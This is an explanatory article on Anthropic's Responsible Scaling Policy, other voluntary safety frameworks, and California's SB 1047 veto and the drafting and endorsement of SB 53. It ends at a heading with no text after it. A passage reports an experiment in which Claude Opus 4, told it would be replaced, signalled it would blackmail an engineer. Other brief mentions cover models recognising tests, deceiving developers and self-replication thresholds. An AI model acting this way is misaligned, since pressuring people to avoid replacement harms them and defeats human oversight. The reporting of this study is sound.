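# Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 and the legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework

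## Voluntary safety frameworks and the vetoed California bill, 2023 to June 2025

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, endorsed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a California bill that would require the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. No other large AI company had yet endorsed it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). Anthropic had published such a plan since 2023, as had several of its rivals, but each company wrote its own, changed it when it chose and judged for itself whether it had complied.

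### What a safety framework promises

Such a plan is usually called a safety framework. It describes how a developer will test its models for severe risks. Its central promise is that if the tests show a model can do a certain harmful thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before it trains the model further or releases it. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the company credited the idea to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and to ARC Evals, a testing group that later became the nonprofit METR.

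Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It covered only catastrophes, which the company defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. The policy was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as providing bioweapon information that a search engine couldn't, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought other companies' best models probably belonged there too. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested whether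 it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level came with two sets of protections. Security measures against theft had to be ready before Anthropic trained or stored a model, and measures against misuse by customers had to be ready before release. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

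Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power a model would have needed to reach its performance without better training methods) and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that passed one test should not be able to develop a dangerous ability before the next.

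### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

Anthropic changed much of this on 15 October 2024, when it adopted version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An ASL, previously a class of model, became a set of safeguards. Separate capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability, determined which safeguards a model needed. Staff would no longer rely on tests fixed in advance and would instead write an argument that a model was still far enough from each threshold. The testing interval went from three months to six, and the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggered ASL-3 by itself. Anthropic's reasons were that quarterly testing had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that fixed tests went out of date.

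In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to a few lapses, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late and failing to get a model's best performance in some tests. It judged the risk from all of them to be minimal. That may well be right, and few companies publish such reviews, but Anthropic was assessing its own breaches, and it then made the policy more flexible.

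Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and version 2.2 on 14 May 2025. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was in force when the company endorsed SB 53. It had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D). Version 3 replaced it in February 2026.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards due |
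|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 for security and for deployment |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 for security, and a written case that the company has contained the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals |
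| AI R&D-5 | Speed up AI progress dramatically | At least ASL-4 for security |

Anthropic set the threshold in the last row at two years' growth in effective compute within one year. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year.

If staff could not show that a model was well below a threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having crossed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision, and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, before going ahead. If ASL-3 safeguards were due but not ready, the company would use stopgaps of equal strength. If it could not, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and pause the training of any model as capable as that one.

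This caution led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, making it the company's first model to go above ASL-2. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stronger protections. Version 2.2 had taken effect about a week earlier, and its one substantive change made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick to get round the model's refusals than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard days before it first had to meet it, and needed only its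 own board's approval to do so, after consulting the Trust.

### The exception for competitors

Even the central promise had an exception, which widened over time. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and make its case publicly as far as it could. Version 1.0 also warned against a race to the bottom, stating that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

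From version 2.0 onwards, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own models would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

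A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may achieve little except losing its influence. But if every developer reasons this way, each one's safeguards are only as firm as those of the least careful frontier developer. Anthropic in effect conceded this by naming government action as the remedy.

### Sixteen signatories and no enforcer

Other developers had taken up the practice by then. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The frameworks use different terms but have much the same structure. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each category on a scale that included "Medium" and "High", while Google defined "critical capability levels" and set an early-warning alert below each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the three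 companies' early policies, found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment. On accountability, all three stated only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

The practice became something like an industry norm at the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish frameworks, including Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company agreed to define thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

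The text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls these "voluntary commitments". Its accountability section covers the companies' internal governance. The commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline and no inspector, and a signatory may revise its approach if it explains why. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

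Anthropic's framework included more internal oversight than the Seoul text required, but the company was still the final judge. Employees could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that officer or the chief executive settled the meaning of ambiguous wording. About once a year, an outside firm would review whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for sharing test results with the relevant people and 50% for replication by third parties, which the policy did not require. No regulator could hold Anthropic, or any other signatory, to its framework. Shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4, one critic pointed out in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the United States had no binding rules on frontier AI.

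### SB 1047 and the veto

California had tried to set such rules in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training began, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the definition of covered models. Companies that rented out large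 computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model that only just qualified, the caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million, and for larger models much more. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. The state and the courts would have decided what counted as unacceptable risk, which developers define for themselves under voluntary frameworks.

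Anthropic, which had pressed for amendments, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the revised bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but it did not formally endorse the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He added that any framework had to rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

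The first objection is fair but incomplete, because the size threshold also kept small companies out of the bill's reach. The second applies well to harms like biased hiring software, where the danger comes from the setting. It applies much less well to bioweapons, where the danger comes from what anyone can learn from the model. As for keeping pace, the bill let its new board update which models it covered.

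Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement that Wiener's office released.

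### The Working Group's advice

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to advise the state. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June. The group took no position on any bill. The report summed up the group's approach as "trust but verify".

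Trust here means relying on what developers know about their own models, since nobody else knows as much. For verification, the group recommended that the state protect employees who report problems, give outside evaluators legal protection, set up a system for reporting harmful incidents, and require developers to publish more about their safety practices and testing. The group drew this lesson from other industries, especially tobacco, whose companies had suppressed research into the harm their products did, but it said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. It was more accepting of size thresholds than Newsom, who had objected to them, and called them "often imperfect but necessary" as long as the state could revise them or replace size with another measure.

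Newsom had asked for evidence, and the report had more of it than was available at the time of the veto. Much of it came from the companies' own disclosures. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the company's early warning for cyberattacks. The voluntary frameworks were producing useful information, but the state's understanding of the danger depended on companies continuing to volunteer it. The group also noted that models can often tell when they are being tested, so a developer's results may understate the risk even if it reports them honestly.

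Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "only time" would tell whether the published frameworks would bring real accountability. Senator Scott Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and his office presented it as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

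## How SB 53 was written and narrowed, January to September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after the veto. Legislators amended it seven times before passing it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). For the first six months, it did not require anyone to publish a safety framework. When the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, its two main parts had both also been in SB 1047. One protected employees of AI companies who reported serious dangers, and the other set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give startups and academic researchers free or cheap computing power.

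Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it from outside the Legislature. Encode is a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI development. The Secure AI Project wrote the supporters' main letter, which argued that the bill would require little of the large companies beyond what they already did voluntarily. Economic Security California Action cared most about CalCompute. At the bill's last hearing, the group's director, Teri Olle, told legislators that Stanford had only 300 of the specialised chips needed for large models while Microsoft had 1.8 million (CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

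### July: from whistleblowers to published safety plans

Senator Scott Wiener rewrote the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group published its final report. The US Senate had just voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. His announcement the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new provisions as a way to put the group's advice into law.

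The bill now contained duties that matched most of the group's main recommendations. Any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a safety framework, which the bill first called a "safety and security protocol", and a risk report with each new model. Developers would have 15 days to report the most serious incidents to the Attorney General. From 2027, the Attorney General could also redefine by regulation which developers the law covered.

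The July text left the size of the penalties blank and relied on developers to report truthfully on themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared this self-reporting to letting students grade their own exams, and on 16 July Wiener agreed to its amendments. The amendments would require an independent auditor to check every year, starting in 2030, whether each large developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. The auditor would also report any passage too unclear to determine whether the company had complied. The committee chose 2030 because few firms could yet do such work.

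The same amendments limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure the committee took from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published on 7 July. They also lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and required developers to disclose their capability thresholds and to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one. The committee passed this version, the most demanding the bill went through, with no votes against.

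### August and September: the cuts

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost the state. On 29 August the committee passed it 11–1 with two changes, removing the audits and raising the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) lists these changes without giving a reason. It labels many other bills' changes as the "author's amendments" but not these, which suggests that they did not come from Wiener. Cost to the state doesn't convincingly explain dropping the audits, because the developers would have hired the auditors and the Attorney General would only have received summaries.

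The remaining cuts came on 5 September, when the Assembly amended the bill on the floor. Wiener told the 11 September hearing that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration", meaning Governor Newsom's. Adam Billen of Encode said the changes resulted from negotiations with stakeholders and the administration. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had to hear the bill again because it had changed so much, attributed all the cuts since July to "opposition concerns".

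| Provision | After the July amendments | Final text, 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation; $1 million for the first; $100,000 or $10,000 for lesser ones | $1 million, depending on severity |
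| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General may make them by regulation | Department of Technology advises the Legislature every year |
| Theft of model weights | Developer must always report it | Developer must report it only if death or injury results |
| Loss of control of a model | Developer must report it if it causes death, injury or loss of property | Developer must report it only if it causes death or injury |
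| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Developer publishes them | Developer sends summaries to the state in confidence |

Removing the audits changed the bill more than any other cut. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* judged that enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify", because the state would probably learn of a broken promise only if someone inside the company spoke up. It saw one indirect benefit in the remaining bill, since courts could use published safety policies to decide what reasonable care means in AI development. It is unclear who wanted the audits removed. The trade groups' July letters do not mention them, but those letters addressed the 8 July text, which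 did not include audits.

The higher revenue threshold relieved companies between $100 million and $500 million of the full duties. The September amendments partly made up for this by giving lighter duties to every developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Under the July version, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would have had none of these duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had objected to defining the bill's reach by company size at all, rather than asking for a higher threshold, because small developers can also build dangerous models.

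**Penalties.** The new maximum fine is $1 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes this as a tenfold cut, which is right for the worst case, but the earlier $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a danger for at least the second time. For lesser violations the maximum rose from $10,000 or $100,000 to $1 million, and companies lost the 30 days that the July version gave them to correct a first minor breach. For any company that can be fined, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a large developer by itself, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

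The source of the change to the law's scope provisions is clearer. In July, the Chamber of Commerce coalition wrote that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who is subject to the law, and suggested review by a legislative committee as one alternative. Under the final text, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions from 2027, and only the Legislature can adopt them. Keeping a major policy choice with elected representatives is a reasonable aim, but it means the law will adapt more slowly.

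The July version would have required a developer to report any unauthorised access to its model weights, which could have covered trivial cases such as an employee opening a file without permission. The final version goes too far the other way, because theft of the weights alone does not trigger a report. Thieves could run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards, and a warning would be most useful to the state before anyone was hurt. The September amendments also removed the duty to report when a model first crosses a capability threshold, and they limited reports of a model deceiving its developer to cases that materially increase catastrophic risk.

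The definition of catastrophic risk also narrowed, and the Chamber of Commerce coalition got much of what it asked for. In its July letter, the coalition objected to counting help with a cyberattack, since ordinary software can also provide that. The final definition covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, a billion-dollar attack in which a criminal gang directed the model would fall outside it. The coalition also asked for exclusions for publicly available information, federal operations and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and all three are in the final text. It also wanted to exclude blackmail and theft by deception, but the final definition still covers both when a model acts without meaningful supervision.

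**Whistleblowers.** San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. They include many of the outsiders who test models for dangerous behaviour. The bill lost its mandatory auditors and its protection for outside testers within a few days of each other. The trade groups had objected in July to counting contractors as employees, arguing that this could confuse their legal status elsewhere. But in the same letter they proposed a new category, "covered person", that would include both. The amendment removing contractors went further than their objection required.

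Companies often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, and the committee noted in July that the most serious risks may emerge then. The final text still requires a large developer to assess those risks, but the developer sends summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see them. Confidentiality may make companies more candid about weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the reasoning. The trade groups had complained that the July text required companies to publish too much detail, comparing it to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online, but they had not singled out these assessments.

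Some of the September changes made the bill stricter. The July version required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. The September text added "comply with" and named a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as an offence that can bring a penalty. "Implement" may already have implied compliance, but the new wording makes it harder for a company to argue that its framework was only a statement of intent. The final text also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

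### The endorsement, the votes and the signing

Anthropic announced its support on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. The version it endorsed therefore became law unchanged, without audits and with the $500 million threshold. Anthropic had not been on the committee's list of supporters in July. No source documents that the company traded its support for a weaker bill, though the timing may suggest it, and neither Wiener nor Billen named any company when they described the negotiations. The only provision that the committee traced to Anthropic was the $100 million threshold, which was not in the final bill.

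The privacy committee approved the amended bill 12–1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 29–8 the next day. The Senate had passed the bill unanimously in May, but that version contained none of the disclosure duties, which makes the eight votes against less surprising. The analysis that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) prepared for senators described the new text correctly, but it was somewhat confusing because it also reprinted an old statement in which Wiener said the Attorney General could still adjust the bill's scope.

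The bill reached Newsom on 23 September. He signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he had vetoed SB 1047.

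## Why Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025

Anthropic (2025) gave its reasons in a short announcement on 8 September. It repeated most of them, often word for word, in a letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff reprinted it in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing on 11 September. Many of the arguments come from Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), its policy proposal of 7 July. The committee had taken its original revenue threshold from the same proposal.

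### Making existing practice compulsory

Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It cited as examples its Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards, which it releases with each model to describe the model's abilities, tests and risks. It added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED (2025) that being open about how the company measures and tests for catastrophic risks was something it "actually already does".

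If so, the most direct thing a law adds is a penalty for breaking a promise. Previously, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment. Under SB 53 the state can seek a fine, and the company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The bill went further than Anthropic's July proposal, which would have made it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework, so that enforcement would concentrate on "purposeful misconduct". SB 53 makes a developer liable for breaking its framework even if it openly admits doing so.

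Giving safety policies legal force also affects whistleblowers. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of law, and the Working Group had pointed out that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Once the law requires the company to follow its policy, California's general whistleblower statute would probably also cover employees who report a breach, including those outside the small group of safety staff whom SB 53 protects. Anthropic had made a version of this argument in July.

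The law also makes it harder to drop a commitment without anyone noticing. A large developer can still rewrite its framework and abandon commitments in it, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When Anthropic restated its case in December 2025, it wrote that commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly later".

The bill formalised existing practice on frameworks and system cards, but it also added new duties. Anthropic's list of what the bill would achieve included reports of critical safety incidents to the state and confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. The state had no channel for either until the bill required the Office of Emergency Services to create one, and neither was among the core elements of Anthropic's July proposal.

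The law does much less to improve the quality of what companies publish. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers' model cards (also called system cards) vary widely in detail, which can give a false impression that some models are safer than others. But the bill sets no particular standard for the new documents. Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the bill allows weak answers.

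### The pressure to cut back

Anthropic's main argument for a mandate was that, without the bill, companies with increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Anthropic said the bill would create a level playing field, a phrase also used in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed. The Working Group had also warned of competitive pressure and a race to the bottom, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

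Anthropic gave no example of a company that had cut back. Its own policy comes close to being evidence of the pressure to do so, because it suggests that Anthropic expects that pressure. Since 2024 the policy had let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor reached a dangerous threshold, and the version adopted in July 2026 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

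Candour also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers let Claude Opus 4 learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model signalled that it would blackmail the engineer. Anthropic published the result in the model's system card, and the committee's analysis then cited it as a "troubling case" of an AI system resisting human control. A developer that ran no such experiment, or kept the result private, would not have raised this concern among legislators and customers. Requiring every large developer to publish its results reduces the disadvantage but doesn't remove it, because the bill doesn't say which experiments to run.

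The argument from competition is hard to reconcile with something else Amodei told KQED. He said Anthropic had done its testing "while being a profitable and fast-growing company", so other large companies could do the same. If safety work costs a company little, competition gives it little reason to stop. The two claims are consistent only if the cost is modest now and will rise as models become more capable. That rise is a forecast, though a plausible one, because Anthropic's planned safeguards become much heavier at each level.

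An example with invented numbers shows when a careful developer would want a rule that binds everyone. Two developers, Careful and Rival, each get half of a market worth 100 if both run a full safety programme or both skip it. The programme costs 6. If only one skips it, that developer releases its models sooner and takes 10 of the market from the other. Careful values running the programme at 9, because it fears an accident or wants a reputation for safety, while Rival puts no value on it.

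| Situation | Careful's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither runs the programme | 50 | 50 |
| Only Careful runs it | 50 − 10 − 6 + 9 = 43 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| A rule makes both run it in full | 50 − 6 + 9 = 53 | 50 − 6 = 44 |
| Each writes its own rules, and Rival's require half the programme | 50 − 5 − 6 + 9 = 48 | 50 + 5 − 3 = 52 |

Without a rule, Rival skips the programme whatever Careful does. Careful then gets 43 if it keeps the programme and 50 if it drops it, so it has a reason to drop a programme that it values at more than the cost. Under a rule that binds both, Careful gets 53. Rival does worse under the rule, so it would probably oppose it.

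This depends on how much Careful values the programme. If the value is below 6, the programme's cost, Careful would rather that nobody had to run it. If the value is above 16, the cost plus the lost business, Careful will run the programme with or without a rule, although a rule still saves it the 10 in lost business. Anthropic's argument applies most strongly between 6 and 16, where a company wants to run the programme but would lose too much business by running it alone.

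But SB 53 lets each company write its own programme. In the last row, Rival commits to half a programme, bears half the cost and keeps half of its head start. Careful is then only 5 better off than if it were careful alone, instead of 10, and gets less than the 50 it would get if both companies did nothing. If half a programme is worth half as much to Careful, it could raise its payoff to 51.5 by halving its own framework too. If Rival's framework requires almost nothing, Careful's payoff falls back to near 43. A real framework could also contain an exception for competitors like the one in Anthropic's policy, and a company that used it would arguably still be complying.

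The example leaves out the possible effects of publication. Customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two frameworks. If Rival's is thin, Rival may lose business or legislators may pass a stricter law. The strength of these effects depends on whether outsiders can tell a thin framework from a thorough one.

### Disclosure instead of technical mandates

Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", meaning SB 1047. Amodei told KQED that he saw a good idea in the earlier bill but worried that "having to comply with all these precise tests would be too rigid" in such a fast-moving field. In July the company had written that methods for evaluating models go out of date within months.

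Anthropic's own history supports the worry about outdated tests, since it had dropped the fixed tests in its Responsible Scaling Policy after a year for much the same reason. But "precise tests" is a stretch as a description of SB 1047. Though the bill had a few specific requirements, such as a shutdown capability, its main duties were general, like the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Such duties don't become obsolete when testing methods change. SB 53 dropped the state's power to judge whether a risk was acceptable, and the worry about outdated tests does not by itself justify that.

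A better defence of disclosure is that it can come first. In July Anthropic had called its proposal an interim step while experts worked out common safety standards, which might take months or years. It also noted that people disagreed about whether and when AI might cause a catastrophe, and that published frameworks and system cards could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they needed to do more. On this view, SB 53 was a way to learn what to regulate. In June 2026, however, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments needed a more substantial role. Anthropic's preference for disclosure over mandates therefore lasted less than a year, though that doesn't show the company was wrong in 2025.

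### The exemption for smaller companies

Anthropic also welcomed the bill's exemptions for startups and smaller companies, saying they were less likely to develop powerful models and "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". At the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, Senator Scott Wiener likewise said he did not want to put the same obligations on startups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI".

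Small companies that train frontier models need not have a safety framework, but they still have the lighter duties added in September. The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener about dangerous actors who stay "under the radar" with revenue below $500 million. He answered that the bill had to strike a balance and that few companies could afford to train such large models.

Cost limits the number of companies, but revenue is a poor measure of who can pay, because a startup with billions of dollars from investors can train a very large model before it has sold much. The Working Group, whose approach Anthropic cited in the bill's favour, had cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. It also feared that such thresholds would catch large companies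 in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids this second problem, because a company's revenue matters only if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

Anthropic had suggested a partial solution to the first problem in July. Its examples of possible thresholds included spending of about $1 billion a year on research and development or on capital, as well as revenue of about $100 million. A spending test would cover a rich startup with few customers. The final bill has only the revenue test, and Anthropic did not list this among its reservations.

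### Not waiting for Washington

Anthropic preferred a federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations", but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Wiener likewise told the committee that one federal rule would be ideal, but that he did not expect one soon from a Congress that had failed to legislate even on data privacy.

Congress had been slow to act, and by the time SB 53 reached the governor, Senator Ted Cruz, who had pushed for the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, had revived the idea in a new proposal, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, explained that Anthropic had opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative". Endorsing SB 53 was consistent with that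 position. One state's law can do much to make up for the lack of a federal one, because SB 53 applies to any covered developer that does business in California, wherever it has its headquarters.

The worry about a patchwork of laws was also justified. New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allowed 15 days. SB 53 partly addresses the overlap with federal rules by letting the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal law or guidance document as a substitute, provided that it is at least as strict. The bill does nothing to make other states' laws consistent with California's, so Anthropic was accepting a drawback it had itself identified.

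### The commercial reading

A less flattering explanation for the endorsement is regulatory capture, in which a company steers regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes his theory that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

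A week after the first accusation, Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported the exemption for companies below $500 million, had "proposed an early version of it", and had tens of thousands of startups as customers. "Damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us," he wrote. He had already told KQED in the week of the endorsement that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

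The claim about startups is a weak explanation of SB 53. The final revenue threshold was five times the one Anthropic had first suggested, and a company that wanted to burden small competitors would have wanted a lower one. Anthropic, whose sales had reached an annual rate of $7 billion by October, was itself among the companies with the heaviest duties.

The commercial reading is stronger when applied to large rivals. Anthropic already had a framework and detailed system cards, so the bill would add little to its costs, while any large competitor that did less would have to catch up. This is the third row of the invented example, where the careful company gains from the rule and its rival loses. A company would have endorsed SB 53 whether it sincerely feared a race to the bottom or wanted to handicap its competitors, so the endorsement doesn't show which motive Anthropic had. The handicap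 was probably small. Wiener's office noted that the EU's AI Act already required companies to disclose their safety plans privately to a regulator, so a rival that sold its models in Europe would already have done much of the work SB 53 required.

Anthropic's response to more burdensome rules is better evidence of its motives, and that evidence is mixed. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, a far heavier duty than anything in SB 53. Anthropic apparently viewed the proposal more favourably than Google and OpenAI did. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that a leaked federal bill Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than a rival proposal in Congress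 and could forestall stronger regulation. He thought it read like the company's "business interests winning out".

### The weaknesses Anthropic named

Anthropic's announcement listed three areas where the company wanted the law to go further. Amodei also told KQED that the bill could have done more.

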